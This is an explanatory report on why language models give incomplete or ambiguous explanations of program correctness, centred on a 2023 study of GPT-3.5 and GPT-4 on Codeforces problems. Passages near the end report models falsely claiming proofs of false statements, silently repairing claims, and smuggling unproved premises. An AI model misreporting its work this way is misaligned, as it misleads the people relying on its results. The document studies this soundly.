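# How language models fail when they explain why a program is correct: omitted conditions and ambiguous descriptions

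## What an explanation of correctness has to show

Given a programming problem and a correct solution, a large language model usually describes well what the code does, but it is less reliable at explaining why the code solves the problem. Two faults recur. Some explanations leave out a fact about the problem that the argument needs. Others are ambiguous, and a programmer who picks the wrong reading writes the wrong program. Li, Tworkowski and colleagues (2023) described both faults in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in *Explaining Competitive-Level Programming Solutions using LLMs*.

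People read explanations of why a program is correct to decide whether to trust it, to change it safely or to learn the method behind it. A gap in the argument matters even when the program is correct, because the same argument may apply equally well to an incorrect program. Finding the gaps requires knowing what a complete argument contains.

### Correctness and specifications

A program is correct only relative to a specification, which states what the program must do, for which inputs and within which limits. *Reference for Lecture 2*, a University of Washington handout on algorithms, defines an algorithm as correct for a given specification if it never raises an error, all its loops terminate and its output meets the specification. Programming contests add limits on time and memory. These conditions must hold for every allowed input, including edge cases such as an empty list or the largest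 permitted number.

Whether a program is correct depends on which inputs its specification allows. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the Washington handout defines the answer for an empty list as minus infinity. Another specification might exclude empty lists, and then a program could crash on one and still be correct.

In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a compact notation for such claims. Its modern form is the Hoare triple, {P} C {Q}. P is the precondition, which is what is guaranteed to hold before the code C runs. Q is the postcondition, which must hold after C has run. A small example:

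```
{ x is a whole number and x > 0 }
y = x - 1
{ y >= 0 }
```

We can check the triple {x is a whole number and x > 0} y := x − 1 {y ≥ 0} by working backwards. Since the code sets y to x − 1, y ≥ 0 holds afterwards exactly when x ≥ 1 holds before. Every whole number above zero is at least 1, so the triple is valid. If the precondition did not require x to be a whole number, x could be 0.5, which would make y −0.5 and the triple invalid. The code and its obvious description ("subtract one from x") are the same in both cases, but the argument for correctness depends on x being a whole number.

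Proving a triple does not show that the program finishes or how fast it runs, so termination and speed need separate arguments. Hoare said explicitly that his notation describes a program's results only if the program terminates successfully, and he listed an operating system's time limit among the things that can prevent this. Under a literal reading of that definition, a program that runs forever satisfies every triple, because it never reaches a point where the postcondition could be false.

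### Loops

Working backwards through a single line is mechanical. A loop is harder because the number of passes depends on the input. The standard tool is a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass through it. Zatloukal (2020), in *Reasoning about Loops*, a set of lecture slides, works one out for a program that adds up the first n elements of a list b, whose positions count from zero:

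```
s = 0
i = 0
while i != n:
    s = s + b[i]
    i = i + 1
```

The precondition is that b has at least n elements. The postcondition is s = b[0] + … + b[n−1]. For the list 4, 7, 2 and n = 3, the running total s takes the values 0, 4, 11 and 13 as i increases from 0 to 3. The invariant is s = b[0] + … + b[i−1], so s is always the sum of the first i elements. The invariant has to pass three checks.

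1. It holds at the start. Both s and i are 0, and the sum of no elements is 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. Suppose s is the sum of the first i elements. The pass adds b[i], the next element, so s becomes the sum of the first i + 1. Then i goes up by one, and s is again the sum of the first i.
3. At exit it implies the result. The loop stops when i equals n. Put n in place of i in the invariant and it becomes the postcondition.

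The checks can also locate a bug. Zatloukal gives a faulty version that starts i at −1, stops at n − 1 and updates s and i in the wrong order. Its intended invariant is that s equals b[0] + … + b[i]. This holds at the start and would give the right result at exit, but a pass through the loop does not preserve it, because the code adds b[i] instead of b[i+1].

None of this proves that the loop ends. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012) proves termination with a loop variant, typically a whole number that falls on every pass and cannot go below zero. The natural choice here is n − i, but it starts at or above zero only if n does, and the precondition does not guarantee that. With n = −1, the counter starts above its target and moves away from it until the program reads past the end of the list. The full precondition therefore also needs n ≥ 0, which most readers assume without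 noticing because it makes no sense to ask for the first −1 elements of a list. The condition that b has at least n elements is easy to overlook because none of the three checks used it, but without it the program may try to read an element that does not exist.

An invariant can also be true but too weak to prove that a program is correct. The University of Washington handout has a program that sorts a list from largest to smallest by repeatedly finding the largest remaining element and swapping it to the front of the unsorted part. After i passes, the first i elements are in descending order, but this alone doesn't imply that the first i + 1 elements will be in order after the next pass. In the list 9, 8, 7, 1, 2, 10, for example, the first three elements are in order, but another pass would move the 10 into fourth place, and the first four would not be. The program never produces this list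 after three passes, because the first i elements are also the i largest. A proof that omits this condition fails, even though the program is correct.

Language models also omit conditions that a proof needs. In *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for the invariants of a loop that counts j up from 1 while j ≤ m. The invariants it proposed were all true, but they did not include j ≤ m + 1. Without that condition, one knows only that j > m when the loop exits, and the proof needed j = m + 1.

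### Description and justification

Furia and colleagues suggest that understanding a loop means understanding its invariant, though they admit that many programmers have never heard the term. Their suggestion points to a division within any explanation between the description of what the program does and the justification of why doing this solves the problem.

Euclid's algorithm, which Furia and colleagues use as an example, shows that describing what a program does can fall well short of explaining why it is correct. The algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers, which is the largest number that divides both. While the numbers differ, it subtracts the smaller from the larger, and when they are equal, it returns that value. From 48 and 18 the program goes to 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, and returns 6. A competent programmer could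 write the code from that description, but it gives no reason to believe that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18. Describing every line in more detail would not supply a reason either.

The program is correct because subtracting the smaller number from the larger leaves their greatest common divisor unchanged, and the greatest common divisor of two equal numbers is that number. The first fact is the invariant. The inputs must also be positive, because given 0 and 5, the program subtracts 0 from 5 forever. An explanation that included the subtraction fact but omitted this condition would sound complete, but it would appear to prove that the program handles a case on which it never stops.

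Hoare expected that writing proofs would help to explain "not only what is happening but why." Forty years later, his *Retrospective* (2009) listed four questions about any program: what it does, how it works, why it works, and what evidence supports the answers. The last question is worth keeping separate from the others because it is the one that tests address.

Passing tests is evidence of correctness, and often good evidence. Hoare conceded in 2009 that his "basic mistake" had been to set proof against testing, since both add to the evidence. One failing input refutes a program, but a program that succeeds on a thousand inputs may still fail on the next. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception: if a function has only finitely many possible inputs, trying them all amounts to a proof. Even then, the tests don't explain why the program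 is correct. Someone who ran Euclid's algorithm on every pair of numbers below a thousand and checked the results against a table would know that it works on those pairs, but not why.

Proofs have a weakness too, because they depend on assumptions that may not hold. Binary search looks for a value in a sorted list by checking the middle element and discarding the half that cannot contain it. In *Extra, Extra* (2006), Joshua Bloch, then an engineer at Google, reported a bug in a version that Jon Bentley had proved correct and then tested for a well-known textbook. Microsoft's *Does your binary search work?* (2006) explains that the program fails when the sum of the low and high positions exceeds the largest integer the machine supports. A proof about ordinary whole numbers does not cover that case. Hoare had seen the general problem in 1969 and advised listing any such assumption about the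 machine's arithmetic among the program's preconditions. One reader of the Microsoft page replied that his own binary search worked, "in the sense that the condition is noted as a limitation". That is a fair defence, because writing down the condition makes the program correct again for a smaller set of inputs.

### Why researchers use contest problems

Much of the research on how well models explain programs uses problems from programming contests, such as those on the website Codeforces. *Idea First, Code Later* (Hadhoud, Elsetohy et al., 2026) describes the standard layout of a contest problem: a prose statement, time and memory limits, an input section, an output section and one or more sample tests, each with an input and its correct output. The input section gives the format of the data and the range of each number, so it supplies much of the precondition. The statement and the output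 section together supply the postcondition.

Contestants can rely on the input ranges. *Validators with testlib.h* (arsijo, 2018) explains that Codeforces requires every problem to have a validator, a small program that rejects any test breaking the stated limits. The validator in its example accepts only lists of 1 to 100 prices, each between 1 and 1,000. Ranges also determine how fast a solution must be. A method that compares every pair of elements makes about 5,000 comparisons on a list of 100 and about 20 billion on a list of 200,000, so it can be fast enough for one problem but too slow for another.

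Correctness arguments also use facts that are not ranges. Some of these conditions are written in the prose of the statement, but the reader has to derive others from the text, such as the subtraction fact behind Euclid's algorithm.

An automatic judge runs each submitted program on hidden tests. Under the Codeforces rules that MikeMirzayanov posted, a program passes a test only if it exits without an error, stays within the time and memory limits and prints the correct answer. Passing the sample tests is weak evidence that a program will pass the hidden ones. Li and colleagues (2023) found that, among programs that GPT-3.5 wrote from the problem text alone and that passed the samples, only 35.1% also passed the hidden tests, while 48.9% exceeded the time limit. Passing the hidden tests does not prove a program correct either. Codeforces contestants can earn points by "hacking" a rival's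 program, which means finding a valid input that breaks it after it has passed the preliminary tests.

After a contest, the organisers may publish an editorial, a prose account that describes a method for solving the problem and explains why it works. Editorials are the closest thing the field has to reference answers for explanations, but they are imperfect. Hadhoud and colleagues found that expert editorials assume the reader already knows the standard techniques, and that a model's longer version was sometimes easier to follow.

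Editorials are also scarce. Practice websites offer many correct programs, but their authors wrote them under time pressure and with little thought for readers. Written explanations are scattered across blogs in no common format, and in 2023 Li and colleagues judged it infeasible to collect them on a large scale. Expert judgement is also hard to get. Hadhoud and colleagues assembled 83 problems with expert editorials and full test suites, but had one elite competitor assess model-written editorials for a single contest, because few people are qualified and the work can take several hours. The contest setting is appealing in large part because a model that could reliably turn accepted programs into sound explanations would supply the missing editorials. And because the judge has already accepted the program, a researcher can study faults in the explanation without first checking whether the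 code works.

Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2026) note in *HoarePrompt* that software requirements are often written in natural language, and their own method keeps even the preconditions and postconditions in English. The requirements for ordinary software are also seldom complete, sometimes for good reason. Hoare expected that engineers would always reach a point where further specification is not worthwhile, and he added that verification cannot catch a mistake in the specification itself. A contest statement is far closer to complete, and during a Codeforces round contestants can ask the jury about anything ambiguous. So when a model explains a contest solution and omits a condition, it could normally have found that condition in the statement or inferred it from there. In a company's payroll system, the same condition may be known only to someone who has since left. Contest results are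 therefore good evidence about whether models can explain a program against a known specification, but much weaker evidence about how often their explanations fail when nobody wrote the specification down.

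## The 2023 study that identified the two failures

In mid-2023, language models were bad at contest programming. GPT-4 outperformed fewer than 5% of human competitors in simulated Codeforces contests. Li and three colleagues, in a group led from the University of Texas at Austin, tried a seemingly easier task. They gave the models a problem and a program that the judge had already accepted, and asked for an explanation. They reported that nobody had tried this with contest problems before.

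### The seven points

A bare request to explain the solution tended to produce answers that lacked crucial information and were hard to compare. So the group made the explainer fill in a fixed form:

1. a brief summary of the problem
2. the algorithm used
3. a step-by-step description of the solution
4. an explanation of the solution
5. the solution in one sentence
6. the time complexity, meaning how the running time grows with the size of the input
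7. a proof of correctness, which the form glosses as "Why this is correct"

The authors classify points 1, 3, 4 and 5 as description and the rest as analysis. Only point 7 explicitly requires a justification, though the models often gave reasons in point 4 too. The form moves from the details of the code to the general argument so that the model can use its earlier answers in the proof. More than 99% of the explanations covered every point.

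The prompt also warned against both faults that the study later found, so they weren't due to a lack of instructions. It told the model to avoid ambiguity and to make each point clear to a reader who had not seen the others. It added that the program might rely directly on conclusions that the programmer had deduced from the problem's conditions.

### Sign Swap

The paper's main example is a Codeforces problem that the authors call Sign Swap. The input is a list of whole numbers, none of them zero. A move picks one positive and one negative number and swaps their signs, so that 3 and −2 become −3 and 2. Any number of moves is allowed, including none. The program must decide whether the list can reach non-decreasing order, in which no number is smaller than the one before it. The accepted solution takes four lines, lightly rewritten here for readability:

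```
numbers = list(map(int, input().split()))
h = len([x for x in numbers if x < 0])
b = [-abs(x) if i < h else abs(x) for i, x in enumerate(numbers)]
print('yes' if b == sorted(b) else 'no')
```

The second line counts the negative numbers and stores the count as h. The third builds a new list, b, which keeps every number's size and position but makes the first h numbers negative and the others positive. The last line prints "yes" if b is in order. For the list 3, −2, 4, h is 1 and b is −3, 2, 4, so the answer is yes. The list 1, −3, 2 becomes −1, 3, 2, so the answer is no.

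The human description of the program is a single sentence: move the minus signs to the front and check whether the result is in order. The human justification adds that repeated swaps can put the minus signs anywhere and that a list in order must have its negative numbers first, so moving the signs to the front is the best option.

GPT-3.5 could not solve Sign Swap. Its program flips one sign at a time until the list has as many positive numbers as negative ones, although no legal move changes the number of minus signs. Given 2, 1, it turns the 2 into −2 and prints "YES", even though no move is possible and the list is out of order. Given a list of odd length, it never stops, because the two counts can't be equal.

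The same model did far better when given the human-written program. Its step-by-step description is accurate and close to a translation of the code. Its proof of correctness is weaker. It repeats from the description that the program puts the negative numbers on the left and the positive ones on the right, then asserts without argument that "this means" the allowed moves can sort the list.

### How the programmers rated the explanations

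For the human evaluation, Li and colleagues took 50 recent Codeforces problems, each with a solution by an expert programmer. The programmer who wrote each solution scored the model's explanation of it on ten questions, from −2 (very poor) to 2 (excellent). Seven questions covered the individual points on the form, and three covered the explanation as a whole: how useful it was as a guide to solving the problem, how clear and unambiguous it was, and how well the model understood the key idea.

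| Mean score | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.81 | 1.30 |
| Descriptions of the solution, and usefulness | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Why it is correct, clearness, understanding | near zero or negative | 0.68 to 0.88 higher than GPT-3.5 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar scores for description, but GPT-4 scored much higher on everything that required knowing why the program works. The bottom row implies that GPT-4 was still better at saying what a program does than at saying why it is correct. If GPT-3.5 scored around zero on those questions and GPT-4 gained at most 0.88, then GPT-4 can't have scored much above 0.9, well below its 1.36 for description.

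A proof could get a good score without being complete. One problem in the paper's appendix concerns Doremy, who may test one contest a day and wants to test as many as possible. Testing a contest whose difficulty exceeds her current IQ lowers her IQ by one point, and she can't test anything once it reaches zero. The accepted program works backwards from the last day. GPT-4 wrote in its proof that going in reverse lets the algorithm "make the optimal decision for each contest", which is what it needed to prove. It also wrote that Doremy's IQ "will increase", which never happens in the problem. A counter in the program rises, but only because the program runs through the days in reverse. The proof got a 1, and the authors call the confusion about direction a minor issue.

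These scores have other weaknesses. Only one person rated each explanation, so we can't tell whether a second expert would have agreed, as the authors acknowledge. That person already knew why the program worked, which makes a missing step easy to overlook. The study also included no problems with a difficulty rating above 2000, because those were too hard for the raters. Codeforces users who regularly solve problems rated 2000 are in the 93rd percentile, so the set does include difficult problems, but it leaves out the ones whose correctness is probably hardest to explain.

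### The two failures

The ratings show that something was wrong with the justifications, but not what it was. The authors identified the two failures by reading the explanations themselves.

The first failure is ambiguity. In GPT-3.5's one-sentence summary of the Sign Swap program, Li and colleagues picked out the terms "original array" and "move elements", which "might mislead the problem-solving if interpreted incorrectly". Only the first term appears in the explanation they print. They attributed the problem to natural language being more ambiguous than programming languages, but did not show that either term had misled anyone.

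The second failure is the omitted condition. Models, they wrote, "may not comprehensively account for conditions stipulated in the problem statement". Their examples also include a condition that the problem statement leaves unstated. In Sign Swap, again, GPT-3.5's explanation omits the fact that repeated swaps can move the minus signs anywhere. As they point out, the problem statement does not say this, and a reader has to derive it from the rule for a single move. In a second example, in the appendix, about reordering an array, both models missed a condition that the problem states.

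The study established that both failures occurred in models that had been told to watch for them, but it doesn't count how many explanations had an ambiguous phrase or a missing condition. The ratings can't replace that count, because a low score for "why it's correct" could reflect a missing condition, but equally a circular argument or a false statement. The evidence also comes from only two models and one contest website.

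### Testing the explanations on a solver

The authors wanted a measure that did not depend on human opinion, so they also tested whether an explanation helps a model write a correct program. The solver was always GPT-3.5. It received the problem and one point from the explanation as a hint, and the Codeforces judge tested its programs. The 165 problems came from the test set of the public CodeContests collection and were all newer than the models' training data. The next table gives the results when GPT-3.5 also wrote the explanations. A problem counts as solved in ten attempts if at least one of ten programs passes the hidden tests.

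| Hint | Solved in one attempt | Solved in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Algorithm used | 1.8% | 6.1% |
| Time complexity | 1.8% | 6.7% |
| Solution in one sentence | 4.2% | 13.9% |
| Explanation of the solution | 6.1% | 23.6% |
| Step-by-step description | 13.3% | 42.4% |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 6.1% to 42.4%, or from about 10 problems solved to about 70. But a step-by-step description is nearly the program in English. The one for Sign Swap is to take the absolute value of each element and multiply it by −1 if its index is less than h. Turning that back into Python takes little insight into the problem. The authors checked that the hints contained no code, but they concede that the comparison still isn't completely fair because the explainer had seen a correct solution.

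The hints also worked better when they were varied. For each problem, the ten attempts drew on ten different human programs, each with its own explanation. Li and colleagues also tested less varied arrangements with the one-sentence hint. Ten explanations of a single human program led to 12.1% of problems being solved. Ten attempts from a single explanation solved 6.7%, one problem more than with no hint. This last arrangement is closest to the position of an ordinary reader, who gets only one explanation. When GPT-4 wrote the single explanation, 10.9% were solved, or 18 problems instead of 11. This is some evidence that GPT-4's summaries were better, but a difference of seven problems is small.

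Among programs that passed the public sample tests, 15.6% of those written with no hint then gave a wrong answer on a hidden test, compared with 27.9% of those written with a one-sentence summary as a hint. This difference seems to suggest that the short summaries misled the solver.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a program that runs out of time also avoids giving a wrong answer. The one-sentence hint steered the solver away from slow programs that try every possibility. Timeouts fell from 48.9% to 14.0%, and accepted programs rose from 35.1% to 56.6%. Many programs that would otherwise have timed out now finished and gave an answer, whether right or wrong.

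A fairer comparison leaves out the timeouts and the few programs that crashed or ran out of memory. Of the remaining programs, about 33% were wrong with the one-sentence hint, almost the same as the 31% with no hint. With the step-by-step description, only 13% were wrong. The authors suggest that one sentence has no room for unusual cases, so the solver writes an almost-correct program. Ambiguous wording could have the same effect, but they did not sort the wrong answers by cause, so we can't tell how many came from each.

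A more basic limitation of the solver test is that it doesn't measure how well a model explains why a program is correct. The solver received descriptions, the name of an algorithm or a running time, but never the proof of correctness in point 7, "Why this is correct". Nonsense there for all 165 problems would not have changed any number in the table. GPT-4 justified programs much better than GPT-3.5, but its advantage largely disappears on this test, which depends on description. On one attempt with a step-by-step hint, the solver solved 15.8% of the problems with GPT-4's explanations and 13.3% with GPT-3.5's. With point 4 as the hint, GPT-4's explanations did slightly worse than GPT-3.5's.

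### Using the explanations as training data

The group had suggested that explanations produced in bulk could teach a model to solve new problems. Li and Mooney (2024) tested this in *Distilling Algorithmic Reasoning from LLMs via Explaining Solution Programs*. They had GPT-4 explain 8,248 accepted human-written programs, then trained smaller models to produce the same kind of explanation from the problem alone. A second model wrote the code, using the generated explanation as a hint. They started from human-written programs because GPT-4 solved only 12% of a sample of 200 such problems, so most of its own attempts would have been poor training examples.

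The new prompt addressed ambiguous descriptions by requiring precise terms and banning vague expressions such as "rearrange it" and "apply some operation". It no longer asked for a proof of correctness, though it still asked why the main algorithms suited the problem, how someone might arrive at the solution and which edge cases could cause trouble. Li and Mooney mention some cleaning of the data but no check for missing conditions, and they expected the explanations of harder problems to be less accurate.

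Training GPT-3.5 on the explanations still helped. Without training, its best result on 246 newer Codeforces problems was 3.6% solved in ten attempts, or about 9 problems. With hints from the trained version, the result rose to 6.1%, or about 15 problems. Training GPT-3.5 directly on the accepted programs lowered it to 1.6%.

One of the printed hints contains an error that the paper does not discuss. The problem asks for the largest sum of a non-empty run of neighbouring numbers in which odd and even numbers alternate. Before training, nine of GPT-3.5's ten explanations confused odd and even numbers with odd and even positions in the list. The trained model's hint has the right idea, which is to extend a run only while the alternation holds, but its step-by-step instructions are wrong because they begin at the second number and never consider a run that consists of the first number alone.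 Anyone who followed them literally would answer 1 for the list 5, 1, where the correct answer is 5.

The model that wrote the code did not follow the hint literally. Its program handles the first number properly and is correct. The model also had the problem statement, so it could correct the fault in the hint. The solver in the 2023 study had both too, so some of its successes may also have come from faulty explanations.

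Later work has less need to explain human solutions. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a training set with 1.2 million reasoning traces from the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, roughly 145 times the number of explanations that Li and Mooney used. Accepted programs are still useful for checking such traces. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), a model writes out the reasoning for a problem using an accepted program and a log of the intermediate values from running it on one input. The log makes it harder to misdescribe what the program did on that input, but it doesn't show why the same steps should work on every other input.

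## How leaving out a condition breaks the argument

If a program is correct only under some condition, an argument that never uses that condition also seems to prove the program correct on inputs where the program fails. This happens with Euclid's algorithm when an input could be zero. The reordering problem in the appendix of the 2023 study is small enough to show in full how this happens.

### A complete proof for one small program

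In the Codeforces problem "Make it Beautiful", a list of numbers is ugly if at least one number equals the sum of all the numbers before it, and beautiful otherwise. For example, the list 6, 3, 9, 6 is ugly because 9 = 6 + 3. The input is a list of 2 to 50 whole numbers between 1 and 100, in non-decreasing order. The program must print a beautiful reordering, or "NO" if none exists. The problem has a difficulty rating of 800, and more than 28,000 users have solved it.

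The core of the accepted solution, lightly rewritten, is short:

```
if a[0] == a[-1]:
    print("NO")
else:
    print("YES")
    print(a[-1], *a[:-1])
```

Here a[0] is the first number, a[-1] is the last, and a[:-1] is everything except the last. If the first and last numbers are equal, the program prints "NO". Otherwise it moves the last number to the front. For example, it turns 3, 3, 6, 6 into 6, 3, 3, 6, where the sums of the numbers before the second, third and fourth are 6, 9 and 12.

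The proof has a part for each answer. Suppose the first and last numbers are equal.

1. Every number between them has the same value, because the list is in order.
2. Every reordering is therefore the same list. It has a second number, because the list has at least two.
3. The second number equals the first, which is the whole sum before it. Every order is ugly, so "NO" is right.

Now suppose the first and last numbers differ, and call the last one M. M is the largest because the list is in order. The program puts M first.

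1. M has nothing before it, and the sum of no numbers is zero. M isn't zero, because all the numbers are positive.
2. The next number is the old first number. It differs from M, because the program has just checked.
3. Every later number has M and at least one other number before it. Their sum is greater than M, because the numbers are positive. The later number is at most M, because the list was in order. So it can't equal the sum.

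### Removing one condition at a time

An argument needs a condition if deleting that condition from the problem allows an input on which the program fails. A sound argument must then use the condition, or it would cover that input too. Li and colleagues give no examples for this problem, but such inputs are easy to construct by hand.

| Condition removed | Input | Program's output | Correct answer |
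|---|---|---|---|
| All numbers are positive | 0, 5, 5 | YES: 5, 0, 5 (ugly) | NO |
| The list is in order | 2, 1, 2 | NO | YES: 1, 2, 2 |
| The list is in order | 1, 3, 2 | YES: 2, 1, 3 (ugly) | YES: 3, 1, 2 |
| There are at least two numbers | 7 | NO | YES: 7 |

The program fails on 0, 5, 5 in any order, because the later 5 always has a sum of exactly 5 before it. If an ordered list may contain zeros but no negative numbers, the program fails only when the list consists of zeros and two or more copies of a single positive number. Random tests would seldom include such a list, so someone relying on them could easily conclude that zeros are harmless.

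The two unsorted lists break different parts of the proof. In the list 2, 1, 2, the first and last numbers are equal but the middle one is different, so the argument for "NO" fails at its first step. In the list 1, 3, 2, the program moves the 2 to the front although the 3 is larger, so the argument for "YES" fails.

An explanation can, however, leave out the upper limits on the list's length and the size of its numbers without weakening its argument that the output is correct. The program would still give correct answers for a list of a thousand numbers, or for numbers in the millions, though the limit on length still matters for the running time.

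Failing to find such an input doesn't prove that a condition is unnecessary. An argument can also mention every condition it needs and still contain a false step.

### What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both described the program accurately, and the rater gave their step-by-step descriptions the full 2 points. But GPT-3.5's proof scored −2 and GPT-4's scored −1. Li and colleagues say the proofs failed because neither model considered that all the numbers are positive.

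GPT-3.5's proof relies on a false reason, so adding the condition "all numbers are positive" would not repair it. The stated reason for moving the last number to the front is that it does not equal the sum of the numbers before it. But in the list 1, 2, 3, which satisfies every condition of the problem, the last number does equal that sum. The program still handles this list correctly by printing 3, 1, 2. The proof also asserts without explanation that no beautiful order exists when the first and last numbers are equal, and it never mentions that the list is sorted.

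GPT-4 did mention the order, and it correctly identified the last number as the largest. But it justified the answer "NO" by claiming that the first number will always equal the sum of the numbers before it, "which is an empty sum, i.e., zero". This is impossible because the first number is at least 1. If it were true, every list would be ugly and the program should never print "YES". A few sentences later, GPT-4 contradicted this claim by explaining that the largest number is safe at the front because there are no elements before it.

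GPT-4 wrote that because the list is sorted, the remaining numbers "will also not satisfy the ugly condition". This step holds only if the numbers are positive. The list 0, 5, 5 is also sorted, so GPT-4's sentence applies to it, yet the result 5, 0, 5 is ugly. The paper's diagnosis therefore fits GPT-4's case well. With the condition that all numbers are positive, GPT-4 could have filled in the missing step for "YES" and seen that its reason for "NO" was false. The "YES" argument needs only one more sentence, which says that every later number comes after the largest number and another positive number, so the sum before it is larger than the number itself.

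Both models had already dropped the conditions when they summarised the problem. GPT-3.5's summary begins with "an array", and both summaries leave out that the numbers are positive and in order. The rater gave both full marks, which is reasonable for a brief summary but shows that the other scores are a poor guide to the quality of the proof. In their later work on model-written editorials, Hadhoud and colleagues have a judge model separately assess the understanding of the problem, the description of the algorithm and its correctness.

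Newer models do much better on a related test. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes BrokenArXiv, which tests how models respond when told to prove a false mathematical claim. The early editions altered true results from recent papers to contradict the originals. A response now gets no points for claiming a proof and one point for silently repairing the claim, for instance by adding an assumption and calling it standard. It gets two points for admitting that it changed the claim or could not prove it, and three for saying that the claim is false.

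When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, models regularly claimed to have proved false statements. On the August edition, none of the 168 responses from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did. Of these, 77 identified the statement as false and 91 reported that the model couldn't prove it. The improvement is uneven, as no open model scored higher than it would have by always reporting that it had no proof.

Such results don't transfer directly to explanations of accepted programs. Since August, BrokenArXiv has replaced altered results with conjectures and predictions that a new paper refuted, so its tasks no longer resemble removing a single condition. More importantly, a model that tries to prove a false claim may run into a contradiction or get stuck. An accepted program is almost always correct, so a model that explains one starts from a true conclusion and may never run into either problem, even if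 its argument has a gap. Removing a condition makes the conclusion false, which exposes the gap.

### A condition that has to be derived

The program for Sign Swap moves all the minus signs to the front and checks whether the result is in order. Its proof needs two facts that the problem statement doesn't contain: the number of minus signs never changes, and repeated moves can put them anywhere. GPT-3.5 missed the second fact.

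Both facts follow from the rule for a single move. A move turns one minus into a plus and one plus into a minus, so the number of minus signs stays the same. Repeated moves can also reach any arrangement with that number of minus signs. If the list doesn't match the chosen arrangement, some position has a minus sign where it should have a plus, and because the totals are equal, another must have a plus where it should have a minus. Swapping the signs of those two numbers corrects both positions, and repeating this eventually corrects them all.

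The program's two answers rely on different facts. If the rearranged list is in order, "yes" is right only if the moves can produce that list, so the proof needs the fact that minus signs can go anywhere. If the rearranged list is not in order, "no" is right only if no other list the moves can produce is in order. All of these lists have the same number of minus signs, and a list in order must have its negative numbers first, so the rearranged list is the only one that could be in order.

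One can't delete a derived condition from the problem statement, but one can change the rule it comes from. Suppose the problem allowed at most one move. Given 3, 2, −4, −5, the program would build −3, −2, 4, 5 and print "yes", but reaching that list takes two moves. Suppose instead that a move could flip a single sign. Given 2, 1, the program would find no minus signs, leave the list unchanged and print "no", although flipping the 2 gives −2, 1, which is in order.

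GPT-3.5's proof only asserts that the allowed swaps can sort the list. It doesn't use the number of swaps the problem allows, so it would read the same under the one-move rule.

Sign Swap also requires that no number is zero, and the program depends on this. Given 0, −1, it counts one negative number, puts the minus sign on the zero, where it has no effect, and gets 0, 1, so it prints "yes". The correct answer is "no", because zero is neither positive nor negative, so no swap is possible and the list can't be sorted. In the proof, the condition guarantees that every number without a minus sign is positive and can therefore receive one in a swap. Neither GPT-3.5's explanation nor the human one in the paper mentions this condition.

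### Kinds of omission

These examples contain several kinds of omission, which call for different checks:

- The explanation never mentions the condition. Neither model's explanation of the reordering program says that the numbers are positive.
- The explanation restates the condition but does not use it. GPT-4 referred to "the sorted array" when it explained the answer "NO", but the reason it gave was the false one about the empty sum. It never drew the conclusion that matters, which is that all the numbers must be equal.
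- The condition follows from the problem, but the explanation does not state it. In Sign Swap this is the fact that minus signs can go anywhere. The bound that GPT-4o left out of its loop invariants is another case.
- The condition appears only in the input section. The requirement of at least two numbers is there in the reordering problem, in the line that gives the range of n. Neither model used it.

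The kinds can overlap, since an explanation may also restate a condition from the input section without using it. The differences matter because a reader who checks for the word "sorted" would give GPT-4 credit for the condition in both halves of its argument. Comparing the explanation with the problem's list of conditions would reveal that the positivity condition is missing, but not the fact about minus signs, which is not on the list.

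Mathematical proofs have a similar problem. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examined eight proofs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three research questions. A manual check found that every proof asserted at least one important claim without proof or citation, as if it were background knowledge, which the paper calls "premise smuggling". In one proof, the model called a claim "a fundamental result", although it is false in the three-dimensional case the question was about. The rest of that proof followed correctly from the false claim.

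The study also tested an automatic check. A program searched for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument", and a second model judged whether each sentence contained an unsupported claim that the proof relied on. All five sentences it confirmed were genuine cases, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the faulty step contained none of those phrases. It applied a real theorem or a valid manipulation where the conditions did not hold.

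The list 2, 1, 2 shows the same mistake on a smaller scale. "If the first and last numbers are equal, all the numbers are equal" is true of sorted lists but false of this one. In an explanation that doesn't mention sorting, nothing in the wording reveals the error. To catch it, a reader has to work out when the statement is true and then check whether the problem guarantees that. Eight proofs from one model are too few to give a general failure rate, and Banerjee and Bhattacharjee chose questions on which other models had already failed in similar ways. But the missed cases are good evidence that searching for suspicious wording is not enough.

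### When an omission is harmless

Experts regularly leave out conditions, often without any loss to their readers. In the comments under awoo's announcement of the contest that included the reordering problem, one contestant gave the solution in one line: "If min==max no solution, else {min, max, (anything)} is a solution". It includes no conditions or proof, but it is correct for every input the problem allows.

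The contestant's method also needs fewer conditions than the accepted program. Because it refers to the smallest and largest numbers rather than the first and last, it works on unsorted lists and turns 2, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 2. The accepted program needs a sorted list only because it relies on the positions of those two numbers. So the conditions that an explanation must use depend on the method as well as the problem. Both methods still need the numbers to be positive and the list to contain at least two of them, since both fail on 0, 5, 5 and on the single number 7.

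Readers of that comment had just taken part in the contest or were looking at its problems, so they could see that every number was at least 1. To complete the argument, they only had to notice that the smallest and largest numbers together exceed the largest, so no later number can equal the sum of the numbers before it. Spelling this out would have helped a beginner, but most of the intended readers probably didn't need it.

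The human explanation of Sign Swap in the 2023 paper is also incomplete, since it leaves out that the number of minus signs is fixed and that zeros would cause trouble. If every such omission counted as a failure, the paper's own human example would fail along with GPT-3.5's explanation, and so would a good deal of ordinary mathematical writing. *Beyond Compilation* (2026), a study of how well models translate mathematical statements into the formal language Lean, lists 18 source statements that are false as written, lack necessary context or use an undefined term. One of them equates the angle between a vector and its rotated copy with the angle of rotation. This holds only for rotations up to 180 degrees. After a rotation of 270 degrees, the angle between the two vectors is 90 degrees.

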